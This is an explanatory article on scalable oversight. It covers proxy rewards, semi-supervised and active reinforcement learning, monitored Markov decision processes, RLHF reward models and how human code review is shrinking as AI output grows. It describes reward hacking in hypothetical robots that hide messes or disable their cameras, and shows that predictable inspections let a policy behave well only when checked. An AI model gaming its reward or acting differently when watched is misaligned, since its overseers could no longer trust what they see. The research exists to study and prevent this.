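# Scalable oversight: supervising AI systems when people cannot check every behaviour

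## What scalable oversight is and why it is needed

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI system correct feedback when careful human judgement is too slow, too costly or too difficult to apply to everything the system does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) named the problem. The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. It considers cases where a system's designers know what they want, or can at least ask a person to judge a given case, but asking often is impractical. The system then has to extrapolate from a small number of answers, and may do so badly. The overseer is the person who judges, or any system acting for that person. The oversight budget is the amount of careful judgement available.

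### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The designers' true objective is the verdict a user would reach after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody will spend those hours after every practice run, so training has to rely on proxies, which are quicker signals that stand in for the true objective, such as whether the user looks happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Some parts of the job are hard to capture with a proxy. The robot should throw out a stray sweet wrapper but set aside a stray phone, and the obvious check is to ask the people in the office whether they have lost anything, which the designers can do only now and then.

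The usual way to train such a robot is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a number, the reward, for how good the outcome was. At each timestep the robot gets an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action. An episode is a full run of timesteps, here one evening's cleaning. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the average total reward per episode, so it gives the robot no incentive to take care of anything the reward leaves out.

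Suppose the office has 20 messes and the robot earns one point for each mess that is no longer visible. One policy cleans 15 of them properly and leaves five visible, earning 15 points. Another sweeps all 20 under the rug and earns 20. A user who spent the evening inspecting the office would credit the first policy with 15 messes and the second with none, yet training on visible dirt favours the second. The proxy is a good measure for policies that only clean, but it fails when the robot hides messes instead.

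Amodei and colleagues describe two general faults that a proxy can let through. The first is negative side effects. If a vase of water stands on the shortest path to a mess, a robot rewarded only for cleaning will probably knock the vase over, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also damage electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every possible harm in advance. The second is reward hacking, where the policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes may simply switch off its camera. Similarly, a robot that uses more bleach probably cleans more under ordinary conditions, but if bleach consumption becomes the reward, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one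 when it becomes a target.

Both faults can occur with any badly chosen reward. Limited oversight makes them worse, because hours of inspection would probably reveal the broken vase and the dirt under the rug, while a glance at the floor would not. Amodei and colleagues therefore proposed evaluating the true objective a few times and a proxy many times. They developed this idea as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes. The proxy can be a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to predict the reward a person would give. Developers can then use it to score every episode with little effort. But if the reward model gives absurdly high scores to some odd behaviour, training will tend to push the policy towards that behaviour.

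### Cost, skill and speed

People may be unable to check an AI system's behaviour because checking costs too much, because they lack the skill, or because events move too fast. These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies.

Reviewer time is the easiest limit to put into numbers. Suppose a system acts 10,000 times a week and a careful check of one action takes six minutes. A reviewer with 30 hours a week can check 300 actions, or 3% of them. Checking everything would take 1,000 hours a week, which would require more than 33 such reviewers. If ten of the 10,000 actions were harmful and a single reviewer picked 300 at random, they would check none of the ten in roughly three weeks out of four.

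An organisation with this problem can hire more reviewers, make each check shorter, choose more cleverly which actions to check, or train a reward model on the 300 verdicts and have it score the other 9,700 actions. The idea of supervision as a budget has also spread to the business use of AI. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to assess AI systems before companies deploy them, reports the oversight burden of a team of people and AI alongside the team's reliability. All four remedies assume that six minutes of the reviewer's attention produce a correct verdict.

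That assumption fails when the overseer lacks the skill. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case by defining scalable oversight as the supervision of AI systems that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. Its example, taken from an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra, is a language model that gives medical advice. The model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with much outdated and debunked material. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or the literature. Adding more reviewers without medical training, or giving them sixty minutes per answer instead of six, would not help much.

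The definitions of 2016 and 2022 therefore describe different situations, even though Bowman and colleagues credit the earlier paper for the idea. Given time, the user of the cleaning robot can recognise a clean office, whereas the people questioning the medical model may never be sure of its answers. Later writers often cite the 2016 paper for the newer meaning. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) attributes to Amodei and colleagues the question of how to supervise systems whose abilities may exceed the evaluator's. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote both definitions and keep them separate. This seems the better practice, because a method that makes better use of an evaluator's limited time may not help an evaluator who lacks the knowledge to judge the result.

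An unskilled overseer needs help with the judgement itself. Another model can point out faults in an answer, two models can debate opposite sides in front of a human judge, or somebody can break a hard question into parts that a person can judge. Bowman and colleagues tested one of the simplest versions, in which people question an unreliable assistant by chat. The shared difficulty is that the help comes from AI systems that the overseer cannot fully trust either, and that might mislead on purpose. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to rank the methods for AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own). The evidence for debate is mostly theoretical, and the evidence for checking a model's reasoning step by step comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where a step often has a verifiable answer.

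An overseer who has the skill and the hours to check an action may still judge it too late to prevent harm. Amodei and colleagues considered having a person approve each potentially unsafe action while a robot is still learning. They noted that there may be too many such actions, or that the robot may have to take them too fast for anyone to judge. For approval to work, the robot must also be good at telling risky actions from safe ones and have something safe to do while it waits. Standing still is not always safe, since a robot that stops suddenly while carrying a heavy box or helping a patient stand up can cause harm.

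When events happen too fast for people to intervene, safeguards must be in place beforehand. For example, engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, regardless of what its learned policy would do. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, which is not the case for general-purpose software agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions such an agent might take, and that reviewing the finished output misses errors that may by then be irreversible. People would have to supervise the agent while it works, when they have the least time to think. The remaining options are automatic monitors that can block an action within seconds and escalation rules, which determine when the machine hands a decision to a person.

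Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Having two models debate every answer may help an overseer who lacks skill, but reading the debates takes time, so the same 30 hours cover fewer actions. An automatic monitor is quick and cheap, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that if the monitor is itself an AI agent, it is open to the same risks as the agents it watches. Requiring a human to sign off on everything can give false assurance if the human cannot check it.

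### Volume and difficulty in 2026

In 2016 the example was a fictional robot, and in 2022 Bowman and colleagues wrote that no existing system broadly exceeded human abilities. By 2026 a shortage of human checking had become common in software, starting at the companies that build AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but someone still has to review the code, and the company describes human review as a new bottleneck. Claude now reviews every proposed change as well. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents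 on claude.ai.

The most detailed figures come from a mid-sized software firm that does not build frontier models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before they are merged) per engineer. By April 2026 there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from about 39% to about 21%.

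The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they concede that this measure misses undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Human oversight clearly shrank at this firm, but it is not yet known whether this caused harm.

Bodkin and colleagues found something similar in open-source projects. They counted the comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of code on pull requests in AI-related projects from 224 organisations. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. They say the decline suggests reduced attention, though cleaner code could also explain it. Each check may also be taking longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations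 by Zhong and colleagues, in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. If time grew in the same proportion, the reviewer with 30 hours would complete about 268 checks a week instead of 300.

Bodkin and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. At Anthropic, for example, about 30,000 agents were at work on the main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and an automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A second system checks the records afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about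 50 cases a week reach a human, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. These figures indicate how much work the monitors save people, but not how many harmful actions the monitors miss.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, November 2026). Anthropic redacted much of the material, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

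The tasks AI systems complete are becoming harder as well as more numerous. In March 2024 the best Claude model could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, the best model could do the same with tasks that take a person twelve hours. Anthropic also reports a standard test in which a model must speed up some training code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. This superhuman result is easy to check by timing the code and running correctness tests. Open-ended work is harder to check. Anthropic puts Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks at 76% in May 2026, but another Claude model judges whether each session succeeded.

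## Learning when most rewards are never seen

If a user inspects the office one evening in ten, the cleaning robot gets a reliable evaluation of its work that evening and none for the other nine. Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning for such cases. In this setting, the robot's performance is still measured by its total reward over all episodes, so a vase broken on an uninspected evening counts as much as one broken on an inspected evening, even though the robot never sees a reward for it.

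### Learning from unlabelled episodes

The simplest method is to discard every episode without a reward and train on the rest. If the user labels one evening in ten, the robot must work about 10,000 evenings to collect 1,000 labels. Amodei and colleagues treat this as the baseline. A good method would also learn from the other 9,000 evenings, ideally almost as quickly and reliably as if the user had inspected them all.

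In the random version, the learner sees rewards only for randomly chosen episodes. In the active version, it asks for the rewards that would teach it the most, and tries to limit both its requests and its training time. Amodei and colleagues thought the active version more interesting, but it can miss mistakes the learner is confident about. *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that such methods usually choose what to ask about by estimating the learner's uncertainty. A robot already confident that a bare floor is a clean floor would have no reason to ask about the rug. Random inspections don't depend on the robot's confidence, so overseers should probably keep some even when the robot can ask.

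Amodei and colleagues list four ways to use the unlabelled episodes. One is to fill in the missing rewards with a reward model's predictions, giving less weight to uncertain ones. A refinement of this method is to let the learner pick out salient events, such as the sound of breaking glass, and request the rewards that go with them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later based a research direction on learning a reward function from user feedback. Reward models that learn from people's comparisons between outputs use a similar method.

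The other two approaches learn from unlabelled episodes, which still show what each action led to. Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of a situation by adding the reward there to the value of the situation that follows, a calculation known as a Bellman update. The record of an uninspected evening makes this calculation more accurate because it shows how often mopping leaves the floor wet, even though it doesn't show whether a wet floor is good or bad. A learner that plans ahead with a model of its surroundings can use the same record to improve the model.

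Much of the task is finding proxies for the detailed evaluation and learning when they are reliable. The robot might discover that a user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation well, and later that visible dirt predicts the user's answer. It could then learn a good policy from very few detailed evaluations, provided it also learns when each proxy stops predicting well.

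Amodei and colleagues suggested a first test on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The experimenter would show the reward in a random 10% of episodes and check whether the system still learned nearly as quickly as when it saw every reward. They thought success quite likely because the rewards in such tasks are so simple. They suggested Atari games next, where the system could use the score on the screen as a proxy for the real reward. To test whether the system would exploit this proxy, the experimenter could let it alter the displayed score without changing the real one.

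### Would rare inspections stop the robot hiding messes?

Amodei and colleagues also claimed a safety benefit. If the true reward is reliable, however rare, the learner has a reason to seek as much easily obtained feedback as it can about what that reward will be. The robot would therefore avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because the user's reaction would then no longer indicate the true reward.

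Whether this works depends on how the developers score the uninspected evenings. In the office with 20 messes, one policy properly cleans 15 and another sweeps all 20 under the rug. Suppose the user inspects a random 10% of evenings, and the developers reward the robot with the user's verdict on those evenings and with the number of messes no longer visible on the rest. Cleaning earns 15 every evening. Hiding earns 0 on inspected evenings and 20 on the others, for an average of 18. For cleaning to earn more than hiding, the user would have to inspect more than a quarter of all evenings, or keep inspecting 10% and deduct more than 30 points whenever an inspection finds a mess under the rug.

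Semi-supervised reinforcement learning is meant to avoid this trap by using visible dirt only as evidence about the true verdict, not as a reward. Each uninspected evening counts at its estimated true value. Once the robot has seen a bare floor score 0 because of what lay under the rug, its estimate for such evenings should fall, giving it less incentive to hide dirt.

For that to happen, somebody must inspect an evening on which the robot hid something. If it hides something on ten evenings out of 500, and each evening has a 10% chance of being inspected, the inspections will miss all ten about 35% of the time. The inspector must also lift the rug, since a careless inspection would confirm the mistake. The input to the model that predicts rewards must include the sweeping itself, because the floor looks the same afterwards either way. And the robot must not be able to tell in advance which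 evenings the user will inspect. If inspections always happen on Fridays, a policy that cleans on Fridays and hides on other days will never receive a bad verdict. The argument is right about what the robot's objective would be, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will receive the information it needs to pursue it.

### Hints in bulk and delegated rewards

Amodei and colleagues described two routes to scalable oversight besides semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In one, distant supervision, the overseer provides aggregate facts about the system's decisions, or noisy hints about the right answers, instead of judging individual decisions. For example, someone training a language system might tell it that sentences contain at least one noun on average. In DeepDive, a system for extracting information from text, users write rules that each generate many weak labels.

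Such hints take little effort to provide, but Amodei and colleagues noted that they are harder to use with agents, because feedback is interactive and an agent's actions affect what data it sees next. An agent can also match an aggregate figure while making the wrong choices. A cleaning robot told that one stray object in ten belongs to somebody could match that figure by setting aside sweet wrappers and throwing out phones. Current language-model training also relies on writing rules once and having a machine apply them many times, in a similar way, with an AI judge applying written principles to large numbers of answers.

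Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work among several learners. A top-level agent makes a few broad choices, such as which room to clean next, and receives rewards only at long intervals. It delegates each choice to a sub-agent, which it gives a synthetic reward for completing the task. Sub-agents can delegate further, down to the lowest level, which controls the motors. If an evening's cleaning involves ten choices of room and 5,000 movements, the top level has to learn about only the ten choices from the user's single verdict. The lower levels get frequent rewards without any human effort.

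Amodei and colleagues called this approach particularly promising, but they added in a footnote that sub-agents may take actions that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals. The original problem then recurs between the top-level agent and its sub-agents. A sub-agent rewarded for a clear kitchen floor has the same reason as before to hide mess under the rug, and the top-level agent may be no better than the user at noticing.

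Hierarchy has been only one of several approaches in later research on missing rewards. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) include the options framework, which gives a learner reusable skills lasting many steps, in the earlier work on partly observable rewards. They consider the framework too limited to describe rewards whose visibility depends partly on chance. Later methods also use a different form of delegation, splitting a hard human judgement into easier ones.

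### What it is worth to see a reward

In the active version of the problem, the learner needs a rule for when to ask to see a reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) applies a fixed penalty each time it asks. At every step the learner chooses an action and whether to see the resulting reward, and it tries to maximise total reward minus total penalties. The model assumes that the overseer answers at once and that the learner can ask only about its current action. These assumptions suit an overseer who is on call better than one who inspects the office the next morning. Asking here tells the learner how good an action was, which is different from asking permission before a risky one.

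An ideal learner asks to see a reward whenever the expected value of the information exceeds the fee. Suppose a robot has a familiar cleaning method that gives a reward of 0.6 per episode and an untried one that either always gives 0.9 or always gives 0.1, with equal probability. The new method's expected reward is 0.5, so trying it once loses 0.1 on average. If the robot sees a reward of 0.9, it switches methods and gains an extra 0.3 in each of 100 later episodes, or 30 in total. If it sees 0.1, it returns to the familiar method and gains nothing. The average gain is therefore 15, less the 0.1 lost in the trial, so trying the new method and seeing the result is worthwhile for any fee below 14.9. If the robot tries the new method without seeing the result, it still loses 0.1 on average and learns nothing.

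The value falls as fewer episodes remain. With E later episodes it is 0.15E − 0.1, so at a fee of 5, asking is worthwhile when 35 episodes remain but not when 30 do. Krueger and colleagues show that in bandit problems, where the learner picks repeatedly from a fixed set of actions with no lasting consequences, the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good, because after stopping the learner knows no more than before and has less time left to use an answer.

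Noisy rewards make it harder to know when to stop asking. Suppose the untried method earns one point on either 70% or 30% of episodes, again with equal chance, and nothing on the rest. A single success would raise its estimated reward from 0.5 to 0.58, still below the 0.6 needed to justify switching. One observation could therefore never change the robot's choice, so a calculation that looks only one step ahead gives that observation a value of zero. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to about 0.64, which is enough to switch. Krueger and colleagues point out that this is why learners following greedy rules stop asking too soon, and that learners have to value a whole series of questions together.

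Calculating that value exactly is feasible only in tiny problems. For six actions with yes-or-no rewards over 10,000 rounds, the standard method would need to consider on the order of 10⁴⁸ states of knowledge. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that estimates how many observations it would take to change which action the learner thinks is best. The learner keeps paying to observe rewards as long as the fees for that many observations are small compared with what it expects to lose by settling on the action it currently favours. In simulations, the rule never quite beat the best alternative at a given fee, but its performance held up better when the fee changed.

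Having to pay to see rewards also makes losses grow faster. In the worst case, the loss relative to always taking the best action grows with the number of rounds to the power of 2/3, compared with 1/2 when rewards are free. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constant factors. When actions do have lasting consequences, the learner can save money by not asking about situations it will meet whatever it does. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position would not help a player choose between moves.

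*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a medical trial of two treatments that are cheap to give, but having doctors evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 per additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny, and someone has to decide whether evaluating another patient is worth £5,000.

Schulze and Evans also found that standard learning methods can fail completely in this setting. Many of them explore by assuming an untried action is good until they have evidence against it. But asking about an action always earns less reward than taking the same action without asking, by exactly the penalty for asking, so a method that picks whatever looks best will never ask and never learn. Their algorithm simulates possible futures, including how the learner would use the answers it received. It came close to the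 best possible performance on small problems, and on larger ones it beat a simpler learner with hand-made rules for when to ask. The tests in both papers were simulations with small sets of states and actions, and Krueger and colleagues warn against reading theirs as a rigorous evaluation.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

A fee per question is too simple a model for many workplaces. A supervisor may go home, a sensor may fail, or the robot may have to carry a device to a particular room before anyone can judge its work. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more general model for these cases.

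An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for rewards, and usually a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. At each step the learner takes an action in the environment and one towards the monitor. The environment produces a reward rᴱ. The monitor produces a reward rᴹ, often a cost, and shows the learner either a number for rᴱ or the symbol ⊥, which means "unobserved". The learner must maximise the expected value of

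Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ), summed over all steps t = 1, 2, 3, …

and this sum includes every rᴱ that it never saw.

The symbol ⊥ means that the reward was not observed, whereas a zero is an observation that the action was worth nothing. If developers record unseen rewards as zeros, breaking a vase in an unwatched room appears harmless and good work there appears worthless. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, demonstrated the effect with a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot earns a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 0.2 for asking to see the reward. When unseen rewards were recorded as zero, watering appeared to earn 0.8 if the robot asked and nothing if it didn't, so it kept asking throughout. Another version, which discarded the unobserved steps, learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. A robot that estimated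 the missing rewards with a reward model soon stopped asking and kept watering.

Unobserved rewards also differ from sparse ones, where the learner sees every reward but most of them are zero. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate this with a corridor. The learner starts next to a small coin at the left end, and there is a large coin at the right end. A button turns monitoring on, and the learner loses a point for each step it stays on. Without monitoring, the learner still earns the coins' rewards but can't see them. If the discount factor is high enough, the best policy is to walk to the large coin without touching the button, but the learner has to press the button first to discover this.

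An optimistic learner never goes to the large coin. It starts with the same high estimate for both coins and takes the small one because it is closer. It then sees ⊥ instead of the reward, so it can't correct its estimate and takes the small coin again. Making the other rewards more informative doesn't help. Even if every empty square carried a visible penalty that grew with the distance from the large coin, the optimistic learner would still go left, because taking the small coin ends the penalties sooner.

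Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from maximizing reward. Their algorithm counts how often the learner has tried each action in each state and makes the least-tried combination its next goal. If the count for that goal is too low for the time elapsed, the learner goes there; otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimated value. To reach the goal, it uses a separate estimate trained on a synthetic reward of 1 for getting there. This reward is always visible, so missing task rewards can't misdirect the search. It resembles the sub-agent's reward in hierarchical reinforcement learning, but here it guides exploration.

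They proved that the algorithm eventually reaches the best policy if the learner can get from any situation to any other, every reward is visible under some circumstances, and the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the real reward or ⊥. They then tested it in small simulated worlds with five kinds of monitor. The mildest randomly hid positive and negative rewards half the time. Of the other four, one penalised the learner for each answer, one required a button press, one offered several experts of whom only one was available at a time, and one required a correct sequence of penalised actions first. Across 100 runs per setting, the new algorithm was the only one that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting.

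Of the five monitors, the mildest is closest to the test Amodei and colleagues suggested, though it hides 50% of the informative rewards rather than 90%. Under this monitor, an optimistic learner that did very well with full visibility still settled on poor policies. These worlds contain distracting coins and other traps that aren't present when balancing a pole on a cart, so the result doesn't contradict the optimism Amodei and colleagues expressed in 2016. But it suggests that whether the learner looks for visible rewards matters more than how many there are.

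### Rewards that nobody will ever see

The 2024 proof requires every reward to be visible at least sometimes. Kazemipour and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since human supervisors may never be available in the evening and sensors may not cover the whole building. The task stays the same when the supervisor leaves, because the supervisor would still give the same verdicts if present. But the learner can no longer distinguish between worlds that differ only in the hidden rewards, so it cannot learn which policy is best, however much experience it gets.

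They therefore aim for the best policy in the worst case. The learner assumes that any reward it can never see has the lowest possible value, and then does as well as it can. In their illustration, one path leads to gold bars, another to a snake, and a third to something the learner can never observe. The learner takes the gold, even if the third path leads to a more valuable treasure.

A learner that assumes the worst about every unseen reward would never try to observe one. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes purely for observation, in which the learner is rewarded for revealing a reward it hasn't seen before. In the remaining episodes, it pursues ordinary rewards and treats those still unseen as bad. In practice, the number of observation episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so they become rarer over time.

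Kazemipour and colleagues tested this in a grid where the treasure gave a reward of 1 and a snake gave −10. Certain squares also gave −10, but the learner could never observe that penalty. The learner found the best worst-case policy even when the monitor, once switched on, revealed rewards only 5% of the time. The 2024 algorithm kept visiting the squares with hidden penalties. The new method did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks from the earlier work and about equally well on the other five. The grid comparison is a little unfair to the older algorithm, because its failure depends on its random starting values. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge that with pessimistic starting values it would also reach the right policy eventually.

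They also derived the first limit on how many steps learning can take in this setting. The limit is inversely proportional to the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so it rises twentyfold if that chance falls from 100% to 5%. In the 5% case, a learner given the monitor's workings in advance needed about 30% fewer steps.

Worst-case policies can be too cautious. A cleaning robot that never receives feedback on the archive room would treat cleaning it as the worst thing it could do, so it would leave the dirt there. A person would assume that dirt in the archive is much like dirt in the corridor. Mohammedalamen and Bowling gave their plant-watering robot a similar ability by using neural networks, which can apply what they learn to new situations. When the robot could see rewards only in the left half of the room, it watered plants about equally well in both halves, though nobody could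 guarantee this in theory.

They then placed cacti in the unmonitored half, where the robot lost a point for watering one but never saw the penalty. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although the two looked different. This is indirect evidence on the rug argument. The penalty counted towards the robot's performance in every episode, but it did not discourage the watering because no observation of it ever reached the reward model.

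Choosing a policy cautiously reduced the problem in a further experiment. The robot could see the effects of watering both plants and cacti in the monitored half, while the other half also contained unfamiliar plants. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models on the monitored half and chose a policy that did well according to the worst of ten models drawn at random. This cautious policy watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as the ordinary policy did, and watered the familiar plants somewhat more. The size of the reduction is uncertain because the ordinary policy's rate for that unfamiliar plant varied widely between runs, with a 95% interval from under one watering per episode to about eight.

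This kind of caution works when the reward models disagree, which they tend to do about unfamiliar things. But a floor with a mess under the rug looks like any other bare floor. If the models have learned only from evenings when bare floors were clean, they will probably all predict a high reward, and the cautious policy will hide the mess too.

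## Training a reward model on a limited number of human judgements

The plant-watering robot learned from numerical rewards, but people who judge an AI system's work often can't put a consistent number on it. They can usually say which of two results is better, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks them to compare pairs of results. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. Developers have used versions of this method to train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

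### From comparisons to rewards

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method in which three processes run at the same time. In the first, the policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn higher predicted rewards. In the second, a person compares pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour and picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared. In the third, the reward model trains on all the judgements collected so far, and its updated scores become the rewards for the policy's next actions. New clips come from the current policy, so people judge the behaviour that training is producing now.

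The reward model needs a rule that links its scores to people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If outcome A has the score rA and outcome B has the score rB, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If their scores differ by 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring clip is 73%. This rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and to more than 99% for a difference of 5. A clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its individual steps, so a judgement of the whole clip also helps train the model's reward for each action in it.

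Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. Suppose the model scores a properly cleaned room 2 points above a room with a lump under the rug. If the person also prefers the clean room, the penalty is 0.13. If the person prefers the other room, the penalty is 2.13, and training narrows the gap or reverses it. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every score would not change them.

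People also make careless mistakes. Under the plain formula, a person would almost never choose an outcome that scored 10 points lower, so one wrong click could distort the scores badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

### What a few hundred comparisons could teach

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the true reward from the learner. Most raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They watched clips of one or two seconds and typically answered within three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

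The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The system learned a lot in most games and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some. In the driving game Enduro it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score, because the raters, unlike the score, rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Q*bert it never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

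People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did, which took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. They could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour.

Clip length affected how efficiently raters used their time. With very short clips, they spent much of it working out what was happening. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips for which the time raters spent on a clip grew in proportion to its length.

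"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and concluded that further savings on feedback would soon bring diminishing returns. Those judgements took a non-expert a few seconds each. If each of the 5,500 comparisons took six minutes, they would take 550 hours, or more than 18 weeks for a reviewer working 30 hours a week, and choosing the right comparisons would matter a great deal.

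### Choosing the comparisons

One way to choose which pairs of clips to show people is to pick those on which several reward models make different predictions. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the judgements. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the three models' predictions varied most. If the models predict a 90%, 50% and 10% chance that a person will prefer clip A, the person's answer will help to show which model is right. If all three predict 50%, they all rate the pair as close, and the answer will probably be less informative. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

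They would have preferred to choose by the expected value of the information, the same principle a learner can use to decide when a reward is worth observing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) takes a related approach from experimental design, the branch of statistics concerned with choosing informative measurements. Its guarantee on the number of labels needed depends on how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case.

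Recent experiments disagree about how many labels such methods save. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing which pairs of language model answers to label. For each prompt, a pool of 30 models wrote answers, and a group of small reward models estimated the quality of each answer and the uncertainty of that estimate. Two of the nine methods were new. They favoured pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, following an idea from 2025 that the difference between two answers matters more for training than how good either one is. Models trained on the resulting datasets performed as well as or better than models trained on standard datasets, with as little as one-sixth of the labels. If the same saving applied to human raters, the 550 hours would fall to about 92.

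*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from actively choosing which comparisons to label. The study used direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its active method picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, and then the pairs of answers whose implied rewards differed most. With the same number of labels, this method was no better overall than random choice, and each training cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model. That model's accuracy on standard tests hardly changed with active choice, but with random choice it collapsed in some runs, and the average fall under one judge was nearly 10 percentage points.

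The difference may come from the available answers. Melikidze and colleagues took answers from 30 models of very different quality, so a random pair could easily be uninformative. Oh and colleagues drew all the answers from the policy in training, and they suspect that almost any pair was useful. They tested only one active method, on models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). In both studies an AI judge provided the labels, so neither shows how much time human raters would save. Active choice makes most sense when the judge is an expensive expert, because with a cheap AI judge the extra computing can easily cost more than the labels it saves.

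### Over-optimisation

A reward model is accurate only for the kinds of behaviour that people have compared, and training pushes the policy towards behaviour that the reward model overrates. After a certain point, the predicted reward keeps rising while performance on the true objective falls, which is known as over-optimisation.

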